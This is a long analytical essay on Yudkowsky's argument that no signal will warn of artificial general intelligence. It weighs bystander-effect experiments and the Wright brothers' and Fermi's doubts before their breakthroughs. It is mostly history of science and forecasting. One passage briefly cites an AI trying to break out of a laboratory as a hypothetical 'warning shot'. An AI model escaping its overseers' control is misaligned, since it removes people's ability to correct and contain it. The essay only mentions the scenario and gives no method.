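# Pioneers' pessimism before breakthroughs and the argument that nothing will warn us of AGI

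## The argument that there is no fire alarm for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on which one the forecaster uses. Some researchers believe AGI could be catastrophic if its makers do not know how to make it pursue what people want. Work on that problem is called AI alignment, and people have argued for years about how urgent it is.

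In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI alignment nonprofit, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that nothing short of a running AGI will ever make people agree that AGI is close. Part of his evidence is that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi each doubted their own breakthrough two or three years before achieving it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced the essay with its closing warning that people who wait until they feel certain will act too late to help much, or only when the matter is essentially over.

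### The plan to wait

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He pointed out that this view implies a plan, rarely stated, to wait until some event shows that AGI is near and start then. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni later defended a version of this plan in which certain milestones serve as canaries in the mine, and reaching them would still leave ample time to act. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replied that if the time between those milestones and AGI is short, people should start worrying much sooner.

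Two of Yudkowsky's objections to waiting need no theory of forecasting. The first, borrowed from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, is that if astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. The second is that anyone with a real plan to wait would have a schedule of what to begin and how long before the landing, and Yudkowsky had never seen one. He also recalled that during MIRI's early fundraising, people who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later. This anecdote about donors comes without figures and is weak evidence.

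He cited three research agendas as proof that useful work was already possible. If he was right, waiting was a mistake whether or not a clear signal would ever come. The fire alarm argument therefore matters most to people who reject those agendas, or who accept them but want to delay most of the work until the danger is clear.

### The smoke-filled room

The image of the alarm comes from social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported it. Among eight groups of three students, none of whom knew the smoke was staged, somebody reported it in only three groups (38%). When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it.

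Any of the three people in a group could have reported the smoke, so comparing the 38% for groups with the 75% for solitary students understates the difference. If all three had behaved like the solitary students, someone would have reported the smoke in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. Retellings sometimes hide this by giving the 38% as a share of individuals. The samples were small, and the much-quoted 10% reflects one person reporting the smoke.

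In another post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gives the two standard explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everybody hopes that somebody else will take on the burden of acting. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces. The essay on AGI uses only the second explanation.

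Yudkowsky drew from it an unusual account of what fire alarms do. He could not remember any alarm in his life that had signaled a real fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who sit through smoke will get up for an alarm. He concluded that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense therefore differs from a warning sign, which is any evidence that an event is near, whether or not people agree on what it means. The alarm makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is now socially acceptable, and it can do that even if it is poor evidence of the danger.

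*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, points out that later writers have not always used the term in this sense. It gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count as a fire alarm only if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would instead be a "warning shot". People have proposed chess, Go and driving as signs that AGI is imminent, but none of these won wide agreement.

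Does the experiment support Yudkowsky's reading? That depends on why the students stayed in their chairs. He thinks people in that position suspect a fire and are afraid of looking silly. But the students who had not reported the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had decided it was not a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. If so, the calm of the others had changed what they believed, and clearer evidence might have moved them without any alarm. (A student too embarrassed to get up would also have had a motive to say this afterwards.)

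In a more recent experiment, described in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off an actual alarm while people did a dull matching task. They tested 150 people one at a time, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Some were alone, and others were with a confederate of the experimenters. The reported totals and odds imply that, in the real laboratory, 17 of 25 people left when alone, 23 of 25 left when the confederate walked out, and 3 of 25 left when the confederate kept working. Only a fifth of the people in the real laboratory thought the alarm was part of the experiment.

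Three in 25 is 12%, almost the same as in the smoke-filled room. So a fire alarm may not make people feel free to leave if the person next to them ignores it. On the other hand, the confederate's behaviour made no reliable difference to how much danger people said they had felt, and felt danger did not predict who left. That fits Yudkowsky's view that the obstacle is social. It also suggests a solution he does not consider, because seeing one person walk out led more people to leave than the alarm did alone.

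Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduces helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in situations that people perceived as dangerous, and they suggest this is because people recognise such emergencies faster and more clearly. The analogy with AI therefore holds best while the danger is ambiguous, and Yudkowsky spends most of his argument trying to show that it will stay ambiguous.

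### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Pioneers, the people who went on to achieve a breakthrough, thought it far off shortly before it came. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus split further nuclei, and in 1942 he ran one.
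2. Everyone else knew less than the pioneers did. The date of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge anywhere in the world, so what an average expert knows is poor evidence about it.
3. Confident doubt mostly comes down to "I don't see how to do it", and that state of mind feels the same fifty years before the event and two years before it.
4. Expert doubt therefore says little about timing.
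5. Every sign short of AGI will be open to dispute.
6. So no signal will create common knowledge that the time to act has come, and anyone waiting for one will wait too long.

The state of mind in step 3 need not be an error. Suppose that a breakthrough has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet (statisticians call this the hazard rate), and that nothing anyone can observe changes the odds. The expected wait is 1/0.02, or fifty years, and it is still fifty years on the eve of the breakthrough. A forecaster who says "fifty years" every year is therefore right each time, but nobody could use the forecasts as an alarm. The model leaves out the point in dispute, which is whether people close to the work can see the odds rising.

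Yudkowsky believes that most experts report how hard building AGI feels with current tools, forgetting that the tools improve, and do not model the odds at all. He asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student to match in a week everything the field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

He also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense can settle what a pronoun refers to. The best score on the schemas at the time was between 50 and 60%. Within months,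 a paper reported a score of up to 70%.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of progress behind its talk of decades. That seems too quick, because he had asked where the boundary of the possible would lie in two years, and a person can be sure that AGI lies beyond that boundary without knowing where it is. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also there, and by Yudkowsky's own account the panellists knew that he might have his company do whatever they named, which may have made them reluctant to answer. Still, people who speak firmly about the next several decades ought to be able to say something about the next two years, and most of the panel did not.

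A selection effect supports the claim that every sign will be open to dispute. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated. Each success is therefore partly evidence of progress in AI and partly evidence that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mainly that a machine could win at chess with methods that do not carry over to much else. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were more general. But people could still say that Go had turned out to be easy too, and with only one history to observe, no one can check how often a Go victory precedes AGI by ten years.

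He adds that prominent sceptics had in effect published their criteria for believing that AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with the tools they had, stop finding their work difficult, and be impressed by an AI's intelligence in conversation. He thinks AGI will already be here by the time all this is true.

In a MetaFilter thread that shares the essay's title, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a commenter objected that AI has had the opposite problem from the pioneers' pessimism, because people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive. This is consistent with the claim that forecasts are poor evidence of timing, and arguably supports it, but it counts against any suggestion that experts err mainly by expecting breakthroughs too late.

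### Two conclusions, and what the stories support

The steps lead to two conclusions that readers often treat as one. The first is that expert opinion will give no warning that AGI is near. The second is that no signal will create common knowledge that it is time to act. Either could be true without the other. Experts might see AGI coming and say so, but the public or a rival group of experts might refuse to believe them. Or experts might notice nothing until some public event, such as a joint declaration by governments, suddenly made precaution respectable.

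The stories of Wright and Fermi bear only on the first conclusion. If they are accurate, they show that two pioneers voiced doubt two or three years before success. They slightly support the idea that doubt feels the same at any distance, although a remark may not reflect how the speaker felt, and nobody has compared these remarks with what the same men would have said twenty years earlier. To show that expert doubt is uninformative, one would need to know how often experts doubt when a breakthrough is close and how often they doubt when it is remote. Two cases picked because they are striking provide little evidence about the first rate and none about the second.

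The stories also do not establish that everyone else was worse placed than the pioneers to foresee the breakthroughs. Yudkowsky infers that if Fermi could not see three years ahead, nobody who knew less could have done so. That inference is usually fair, but it fails if the pioneer was more pessimistic than his colleagues, or if an outsider who watches the trend can predict better than an insider focused on the current obstacle.

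The Wright and Fermi stories provide no evidence about common knowledge. Wright was talking to his brother, and Fermi was giving a professional judgement of an experiment that had not yet worked. Neither story involves a public sign whose meaning people disputed. The second conclusion therefore rests on the smoke-filled room experiment, the selection effect, and the premise that people will not act without social permission. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, has since argued against that premise.

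Yudkowsky offers a test of that premise. He asks readers to imagine that they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feel too unsure to act, and then to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right policy. If acting now feels quite different in the second case, uncertainty about the date was not the reason for their hesitation.

He has a further reason for pessimism, which he calls the law of continued failure and which would apply even if an alarm did ring. He argues that a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of them, because a country able to learn from the theft would not have used such passwords. In the same way, institutions that ignore aliens due in thirty years will mishandle aliens due in five. He names no country, but the description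 fits American Social Security numbers and the breach that the credit bureau Equifax disclosed in September 2017, a month before the essay. This is the least supported part of the essay, because that single case was then too recent to show how the country would respond, and he offers no historical survey of how institutions behave after a shock.

### What the essay concedes

The essay makes a weaker claim than its title. Yudkowsky writes that three months before Fermi's reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was impossible or decades away, because by then he knew everything that was going on and saw how to do it. This means that the leading insiders do find out before the event, but it is uncertain how long before and whether they tell anyone.

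He also allows that forecasts may be possible one or two years ahead, but thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible beyond that. He does not hold that "fifty years" is a sign of imminent success, since people also said it when the thing really was fifty years away. He grants that there may be smoke, meaning real evidence that AGI is near, and says AlphaGo changed his mind about how hard human learning is to match. He admits he has no citation for a second remark he attributes to Fermi, that net power from fission would be fifty years off even if it was possible.

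*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is milder. It leaves open whether AGI will take ten more years or arrive tomorrow, and says only that it is "not clear how much more warning we're ever going to get". It also gives Wilbur Wright's estimate of the time until flight as a thousand years instead of fifty.

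### What the essay predicts

Several of the essay's claims about the future are definite enough to check:

- Timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI will arrive, will stay murky until very near the end. After each advance people will still not know how many more they need. Sober researchers may come round to saying fifteen years, or even ten, but others will go on disagreeing with them in the last years or months.
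- Heads of major AI laboratories will still be publishing articles that mock the fear of extinction and call it a distraction from respectable problems, such as loan-approval software that absorbs human prejudice.
- No sign will win general acceptance ten, five or two years before AGI.
- If the public does panic, it will be by coincidence. The cause might be a Hollywood film, the fear will fix on relatively trivial dangers, and its timing will have nothing to do with how close AGI really is.

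The prediction about laboratory heads is the easiest to check, because their articles and speeches are public and can be read before AGI arrives. The forecasts about timelines and accepted signs could be disproved before then if people came to agree, but only the arrival of AGI could confirm them. Judging whether a panic was a coincidence would require knowing the true timeline and what had frightened people.

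Yudkowsky's prediction is also too easy to satisfy if read literally. He predicts that there will be no unmistakable sign "that everyone knows and agrees on", so a single professor who disagreed would be enough to prove him right. The smoke-filled room experiment suggests a lower standard, in which people leave a building once enough others agree that leaving no longer feels embarrassing.

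## Wilbur Wright's fifty years, 1901 to 1908

Yudkowsky's story about Wilbur Wright comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, at a banquet where the Aéro-Club de France awarded him its gold medal. His first flights at Le Mans had astonished the French three months earlier. Wilbur admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Two years later the brothers were flying. He said he was so shocked by how wrong he had been that he had avoided making predictions ever since.

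### Three versions of one remark

The banquet certainly took place. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, a chronology of the brothers' lives, records that the minister of public works presided and that Wilbur received two gold medals and 5,000 francs. Wilbur's exact words are less certain. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* has "men would not fly for 50 years" and "my inability as a prophet". Quotosaurus has "man" instead of "men" and "impotence" instead of "inability", and its version ends with Wilbur saying that he distrusts himself as well as avoiding predictions. Great Aviation Quotes gives the date and occasion but cites no printed text. Quotosaurus gives no source and puts Wilbur's birth four years too early.

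The two versions express the same ideas but differ in many words, as two translations of one text would, so at least one of them may have been translated into French and back. Readers can check the wording in the published edition, *The Papers of Wilbur and Orville Wright*. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the exact wording, because both versions have the same year, listener and prediction of fifty years.

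The brothers also gave other versions. According to the magazine Flying, Wilbur wrote about a decade later that he had predicted men would fly some day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying on the journey home that man would not fly within a thousand years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* presents both versions and compares the remark to a fish that grows after it gets away. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book presumably took its thousand years from there. Wilbur was 34 in August 1901 and Orville had just turned 30, so "not within our lifetime" and "fifty years" mean roughly the same. The thousand years was probably a figure of speech, whichever brother supplied it.

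All three versions are recollections, and the earliest dates from seven years after the event. An online museum's history of the Wrights, also called *Not Within a Thousand Years*, quotes a letter their sister Katharine wrote to their father the week the brothers came home. She told him that they had little to say about flying and could talk only about how disagreeable one of their companions had been. That fits with the brothers being discouraged on the journey home, though she mentions no prediction.

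Wilbur told the banquet that he had refrained from all prediction since 1903, which was untrue. In January 1908 he had made two predictions in letters to Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer and the brothers' chief correspondent on flight. One was about his rivals, and the other was that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. He was making fun of himself to entertain an audience, so the figure of fifty years is not very reliable. The discouragement is better attested, because both brothers remembered it.

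Yudkowsky also changes the prediction slightly, from men flying to powered flight. Wilbur must have meant something more than gliding, since men had already left the ground in gliders by 1901 and he himself had covered 389 feet that August. Powered flight is a fair reading, because in his next sentence he treats the flights of 1903 as the refutation. In 1901, however, he had no engine and was trying to stay in the air long enough to practise steering, so he may have been thinking of sustained flight of any kind.

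### Why the 1901 glider disappointed the brothers

The Wrights made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. In July 1901 they took their second glider to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina. It had a span of 22 feet and was the largest glider anyone had flown. They had based its size on figures by Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer who died after a crash in 1896. According to *Not Within a Thousand Years*, the glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated and more drag than they expected.

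Engineers of the day calculated lift like this:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. The number k, called Smeaton's coefficient after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, is the push in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour gives each square foot of a flat plate facing it squarely. C is the wing's lift as a fraction of the push on such a plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from Lilienthal's table. The accepted value of k was 0.005, but the brothers later measured it at about 0.0033.

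Take a wing of 290 square feet, the area of the 1901 glider, in the wind of 17 miles per hour for which they designed it, and let C be 0.55, about what Lilienthal's table gave for an angle of three degrees. The two values of k then give:

- 0.005 × 290 × 17² × 0.55 ≈ 230 pounds
- 0.0033 × 290 × 17² × 0.55 ≈ 152 pounds

The first figure is one and a half times the second. The glider weighed 98 pounds, so the old coefficient leaves 132 pounds for the pilot, which is nearly enough for Wilbur, who was slim. The better coefficient leaves 54 pounds. Because lift grows with the square of the speed, the glider would have needed a wind of about 21 miles per hour to make up the difference.

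Correcting k accounts for only part of the shortfall. It brings the predicted lift down to two thirds of the original figure, but the brothers had measured one third, which leaves a factor of two to explain. Much of that came from the shape of the wing. Lilienthal's table described one particular wing, and the Wrights had applied it to a stubbier one, only about three times as long as it was deep. In August 1901 they knew none of this, but they suspected Lilienthal's measurements and, as Mississippi State University notes, were aware that Smeaton's coefficient might be wrong too.

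They also had trouble with control. The Wrights steered by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. In mid-August Wilbur tried deliberate turns and found that the glider sometimes swung the opposite way, which the brothers couldn't explain either. On one flight it slid sideways into the sand and threw him through the front elevator, splitting his forehead.

Chanute, who watched the flights of 8 and 9 August, told the brothers that nobody had ever achieved better results. Wilbur did not dispute this, but he considered the season a failure given the time and money they had spent and how much work remained. The person in camp who knew the most about the machine was therefore the least hopeful, which makes Yudkowsky's inference from the pioneer's doubts to everyone else's shaky here. Chanute named no date, so he did not foresee 1903, but he was a better judge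 of the brothers' progress than Wilbur was.

Wilbur may also have misread what the faulty tables meant. If the published data had been sound, the failure of a carefully built glider would have been bad news for everyone who hoped to fly. Because the data were unreliable, earlier failures were much weaker evidence of how hard flight was. Orville came to see it this way long afterwards. He says it was in a way encouraging that they could not rely on their predecessors' work, because it meant they needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. O'Malley quotes the passage, by the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly, in *It was encouraging to learn*.

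### From the wind tunnel to the first flight

About a week after the brothers got home, Chanute invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits this invitation with saving their work, because preparing the speech forced Wilbur to review everything they had done.

He gave the talk, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), on 18 September, less than a month after the remark on the journey home. He told the engineers that people already knew, up to a point, how to build wings and engines. The remaining problem was balancing and steering, and once somebody solved it, the age of flying machines would have arrived. He gave no date, so he could still have believed that flight was fifty years away, but he didn't talk like someone who had given up on the problem.

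He also told them that the best published figures for air pressure on wings seemed to contain serious errors. Orville, back in Dayton, worried about accusing eminent men of a mistake that might be his and Wilbur's own. He built a small wind tunnel from what looked like an old starch box and ran tests for a day. The results supported Wilbur but did not cover the small angles that matter most in flight, so the brothers cut the harshest criticism from the printed version of the talk and built a better tunnel.

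This one was a wooden box six feet long, with a fan driven by the shop's gas engine and a balance made from bicycle-spoke wire and pieces of hacksaw blade. Over about two months they tested more than two hundred wing shapes. They balanced each one against a flat plate in the same airflow, so they could find C without knowing k or the exact wind speed. They learned that long, narrow wings lift better than short, deep ones and that the deeply curved wings then in favour were inefficient. They stopped before Christmas because they had a bicycle business to run.

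The Wrights still had not decided to build another glider. Chanute wrote that he was sorry to see them stop, since he was sure that further experiments would bring important results. But they were now hesitating over whether to spend more time and money on a hobby, which is different from believing that nobody alive would see men fly.

In September 1902 the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk with a glider designed from their own tables. Its wings were about six times as long as they were deep. They made more than a thousand glides in two months, several over 600 feet, and the machine was about twice as efficient as any earlier glider. But on roughly one flight in fifty it tipped to one side and spun into the sand, whatever the pilot did. Orville worked out why one night when too much coffee kept him awake. As the glider slipped sideways, the air struck its fixed tail and made the turn worse.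 The brothers made the tail movable and connected it to the wires that twisted the wings.

By the time they went home that autumn, the brothers believed they could build a powered machine that would fly. The summer before, they had got only a third of the lift they had calculated. Their new glider performed as they had calculated, and they expected to be able to work out the next machine's performance before building it.

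The Wrights needed an engine of at least eight horsepower that weighed no more than twenty pounds per horsepower. No manufacturer would supply one, so they built one with their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, and got about twelve horsepower. They also had no usable theory of propellers. Orville and Wilbur Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they came to think of a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them design one from the same wind-tunnel tables.

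In his 1903 letters, Wilbur wrote of the first flight as weeks away. On 9 September he told Chanute to expect no trial much before 25 October. In a letter from camp, quoted in American Heritage's *Air Age Was Now*, Orville told Katharine that things were starting better than the year before. When the first full-sized machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed in October, Wilbur wrote to Chanute that it seemed to be "our turn to throw now" and wondered what their luck would be. He no longer doubted that a machine would soon fly, though he was unsure whether the brothers' own would.

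The first trial came on 14 December, seven weeks later than Wilbur had said. The machine rose too steeply, stalled and came down after a few seconds. In a letter home that evening, published in *Letters from Wilbur Wright*, he wrote that the success was "only partial". But he blamed his own handling and told the family that final success was no longer in question. Three days later the brothers made four flights, the longest of 59 seconds.

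Nobody knows exactly when Wilbur gave up his fifty-year prediction, but the range is fairly narrow. He made it in late August 1901. Within a month he was arguing in public about how to solve the problem, and by the end of October 1902 at the latest, he and Orville thought they had solved it. They were therefore confident at most fourteen months after the prediction, and the flight came another fourteen months later. Chanute's encouragement got the brothers working again, but they changed their minds because of their own measurements.

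### Who could have known

The Wrights therefore had more than a year's warning of their own success, and Chanute had nearly as much. In November 1900 Wilbur had offered to tell him anything he wanted to know if he did not publish the details. The brothers gave him copies of their wind-tunnel tables. In July 1903 Wilbur explained to him how the wires to the wing tips also moved the tail, and told him to keep it to himself, because French and German law would void a patent on anything already in print. In August they discussed the lifting area of the powered machine, which Wilbur put at a little over 305 square feet at 18 miles per hour. A few friends also knew parts of the story, including George Spratt, who had camped with the brothers in 1901.

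Outside this circle, clues were available, but very few people could use them. The engineers' journal printed Wilbur's talk in December 1901. It was also public knowledge that engines were getting lighter. Chanute, introducing the talk, recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, three times what the Wrights would later ask for. In 1903 Chanute lectured in Paris about the gliding and showed photographs. A French report, which he quoted in a letter to Wilbur in May 1910, described a motor as the next step.

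The French had public access to most of the information they needed, but it helped them little. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, they misunderstood what they had heard, failed to match the Wrights' gliding and concluded that the brothers had done nothing important. Without the Wrights' skill as pilots, it was hard to tell how useful the information was.

Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly* notes that most enthusiasts would have expected Langley to fly first. He had War Department money and a staff, but his machine failed on 7 October and again on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. Anyone judging by his project, the best known, would have grown more pessimistic in those last ten weeks. The wider public had little reason to pay attention, since several eminent scientists had dismissed the idea and flight was the accepted "standard of impossibility",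 as Wilbur put it in a 1909 deposition reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*.

The flights did not end the disbelief. Three weeks later the brothers sent a correspondent in New York a cutting of the only newspaper report they considered authentic, with a letter now in the Shapell collection. In October 1905, when they could already fly in circles for half an hour, Chanute marvelled that they had stayed out of the papers so long. Kelly argued in *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955) that the brothers had not been especially secretive and that journalists could not believe that men had flown.

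Paris newspapers were still calling Wilbur a bluffer in the summer of 1908. On 8 August he settled the argument by flying for a minute and 45 seconds at Le Mans, before a crowd that included many members of the Aéro-Club. In Yudkowsky's terms, the flight created common knowledge more than four and a half years after the breakthrough.

### Five years for the rivals

On 1 January 1908, seven months before that demonstration, Wilbur wrote to Chanute that he still thought anyone else would need at least five years to reach "an independent solution of the flying problem". His banquet speech did not mention this forecast.

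Wilbur gave reasons for this forecast, unlike his remark of 1901. Two years earlier, three leading French enthusiasts, Ernest Archdeacon, Alberto Santos-Dumont and Ferdinand Ferber, had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months, but it had not. Wilbur also thought the French machines of 1907 were only a small advance on the one Santos-Dumont flew in 1906. Chanute replied that he was glad to infer that the competitors were less of a threat than he had feared.

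On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman, an Englishman living in France, flew a one-kilometre closed circuit in a machine built by the Voisin brothers and won a 50,000-franc prize. Three days later Wilbur told Chanute that other people's progress had been much slower than expected. He did not mention Farman's flight and may not have heard of it.

Farman proved Wilbur wrong if solving the problem meant taking off under power, flying round a circuit and landing. Wilbur wrote that he "still" held to the prediction, so he had made it before the letter. If he made it when the French made theirs, the five years ran until about 1911, and if they began with the letter, until 1913. Farman made his flight years before either date.

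Wilbur very likely meant something harder. The Wrights had made comparable flights in 1904, but it took them another year to build a machine they thought practical. The Europeans lacked control. They treated the aeroplane as a car with wings, to be driven off the ground and steered, and had not learned to bank into a turn. Dayton History Books' *When Wilbur Wright Won France* records that after the first flight at Le Mans, the aviator Louis Blériot readily told a newspaper that the Wright machine was better than the French ones.

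The word "independent" makes the forecast even harder to disprove, because the rivals had information about the Wrights' work. French builders had heard Chanute's lecture, and one French paper called Farman's aeroplane an approximate copy of the Wrights'. In January 1908 the brothers answered a request for technical data from Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the secretary of a rival American group. In May a French magazine described their machine from the patent drawings, and from August anyone could watch it fly at Le Mans. Nobody can know how long the rivals would have needed on their own, because these public flights ended the test after seven months.

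Even so, Wilbur's estimate of five years looks too long. In January 1908 Farman was a little over three years behind the Wrights, and in July, before Wilbur had flown in France, Farman stayed in the air for about twenty minutes. Builders improving at that rate would probably have learned to bank and turn well before 1913. Wilbur was right that his rivals had not solved the central problem, but he probably overestimated how long they would need. He also had a motive for thinking them slow, since he was trying to sell the machine to governments. He told Chanute that the belief that others would soon catch up had been one of the serious obstacles to a sale.

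Wilbur seems to have underestimated how fast flight would advance twice, first when he was discouraged and later when he was well ahead. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of pioneers as forecasters. But Wilbur's remark about fifty years is a weak example of an expert failing to see a breakthrough coming, because he made it after a bad summer and the brothers' own tests overturned it more than a year before they flew. Their story better supports Yudkowsky's argument about what outsiders could see, since during that last year a handful of people had good reason to expect powered flight, while the public watched Langley's machine fall into the Potomac.

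## Fermi's ten per cent, 1939 to 1942

Yudkowsky's other pioneer, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, gave a probability instead of a date. In early 1939 he gave a 10% chance that uranium would behave in the way a chain reaction requires. On 2 December 1942 he ran the first chain reaction, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. This was nearly four years later, not the three given in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Whether he made a mistake depends on exactly what he thought had a 10% chance, and on what anyone could have known about it in early 1939.

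### What a chain reaction needs

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process now called fission. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the discovery totally unexpected, although Fermi's group in Rome had begun firing neutrons at uranium in 1934.

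Splitting a nucleus releases a great deal of energy, but somebody has to supply a neutron each time. The process can keep itself going only if each fission also throws out fresh neutrons, which physicists call secondary neutrons, and if enough of those split further nuclei. The multiplication factor k measures this. It is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the last, and in its simplest form:

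k = ν × p

Here ν is the average number of neutrons from each fission, and p is the share of them that cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. With two neutrons per fission, more than half must cause another fission for k to exceed 1. With 2.5, about the true figure for uranium, slightly more than 40% is enough.

Small differences in k around 1 have enormous effects. If k is 0.99, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 366 after 100 generations and to none after 1,000. If k is 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. A physicist who measures a k slightly below 1 therefore doesn't have a self-sustaining chain reaction, but may need only purer materials or a better arrangement to get one.

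### The conversation at Columbia

The story of the 10% comes from Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been looking for a chain reaction since 1933. In January 1939 he heard about fission while visiting his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton. He thought at once that the fragments must emit neutrons, and wanted to ask Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, to help keep any such finding from the Germans. But he came down with a fever and spent a week or more in bed. Meanwhile, Fermi talked about neutrons from fission at a physics meeting in Washington on 26 January.

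When Szilard recovered, he asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that fission very likely released neutrons. This might lead to a chain reaction, which might lead to bombs, so Szilard wanted the physicists to keep it secret. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Rabi did not know why, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask.

Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said "10 per cent". Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

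Szilard then wrote on 2 February to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot about secrecy, so the conversation probably took place in the last days of January, when news of fission was less than six weeks old.

Szilard's wife taped these recollections around 1960, more than twenty years after the event and some years after Fermi's death. Szilard had also taken one side in the argument he was describing, and he had polished the story. Fermi's assistant Herbert Anderson remembered Szilard repeating its moral, about what it means to be conservative, "with a twinkle in his eye". The ten per cent figure is probably right, since Rabi's reply would make little sense without it.

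### What the figure referred to

Fermi told Rabi that neutrons might be emitted and that a chain reaction might follow. He gave the 10% when Rabi asked about the "remote possibility", a phrase Fermi had applied to the neutrons. In the 1968 text, the chain reaction then follows "of course". Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, quotes a slightly different version from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. That version has "of course perhaps", which makes the chain reaction a second uncertainty.

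Fermi's ten per cent may have been the chance that fission released any neutrons, or the chance that it released enough to sustain a chain reaction. Weart favours the second reading in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), writing that Fermi thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons.

The 2017 essay paraphrases this as 90% confidence that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is fair on either reading, because a chain reaction requires neutrons. But the paraphrase makes Fermi sound as if he had studied a technology and rejected it, when he was guessing at a quantity nobody had yet measured. He also gave no opinion on how long anything would take.

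Fermi had raised the possibility himself. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), recalls Fermi telling the Washington meeting that neutrons might escape during the splitting, because the fragments would have far too many of them. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. It might split into barium and krypton. The most common stable forms of these elements also have 92 protons between them but only 130 neutrons, which leaves 14 too many. The fragments could emit some of these at once, and others could turn into protons through beta decay, which is usually slower. Nobody knew in January 1939 how the surplus would divide between the two processes.

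Fermi left Washington before the meeting ended. By 29 January he was back at Columbia giving Anderson a list of experiments to do right away. He must therefore have said "Nuts!" within days of starting to test the idea.

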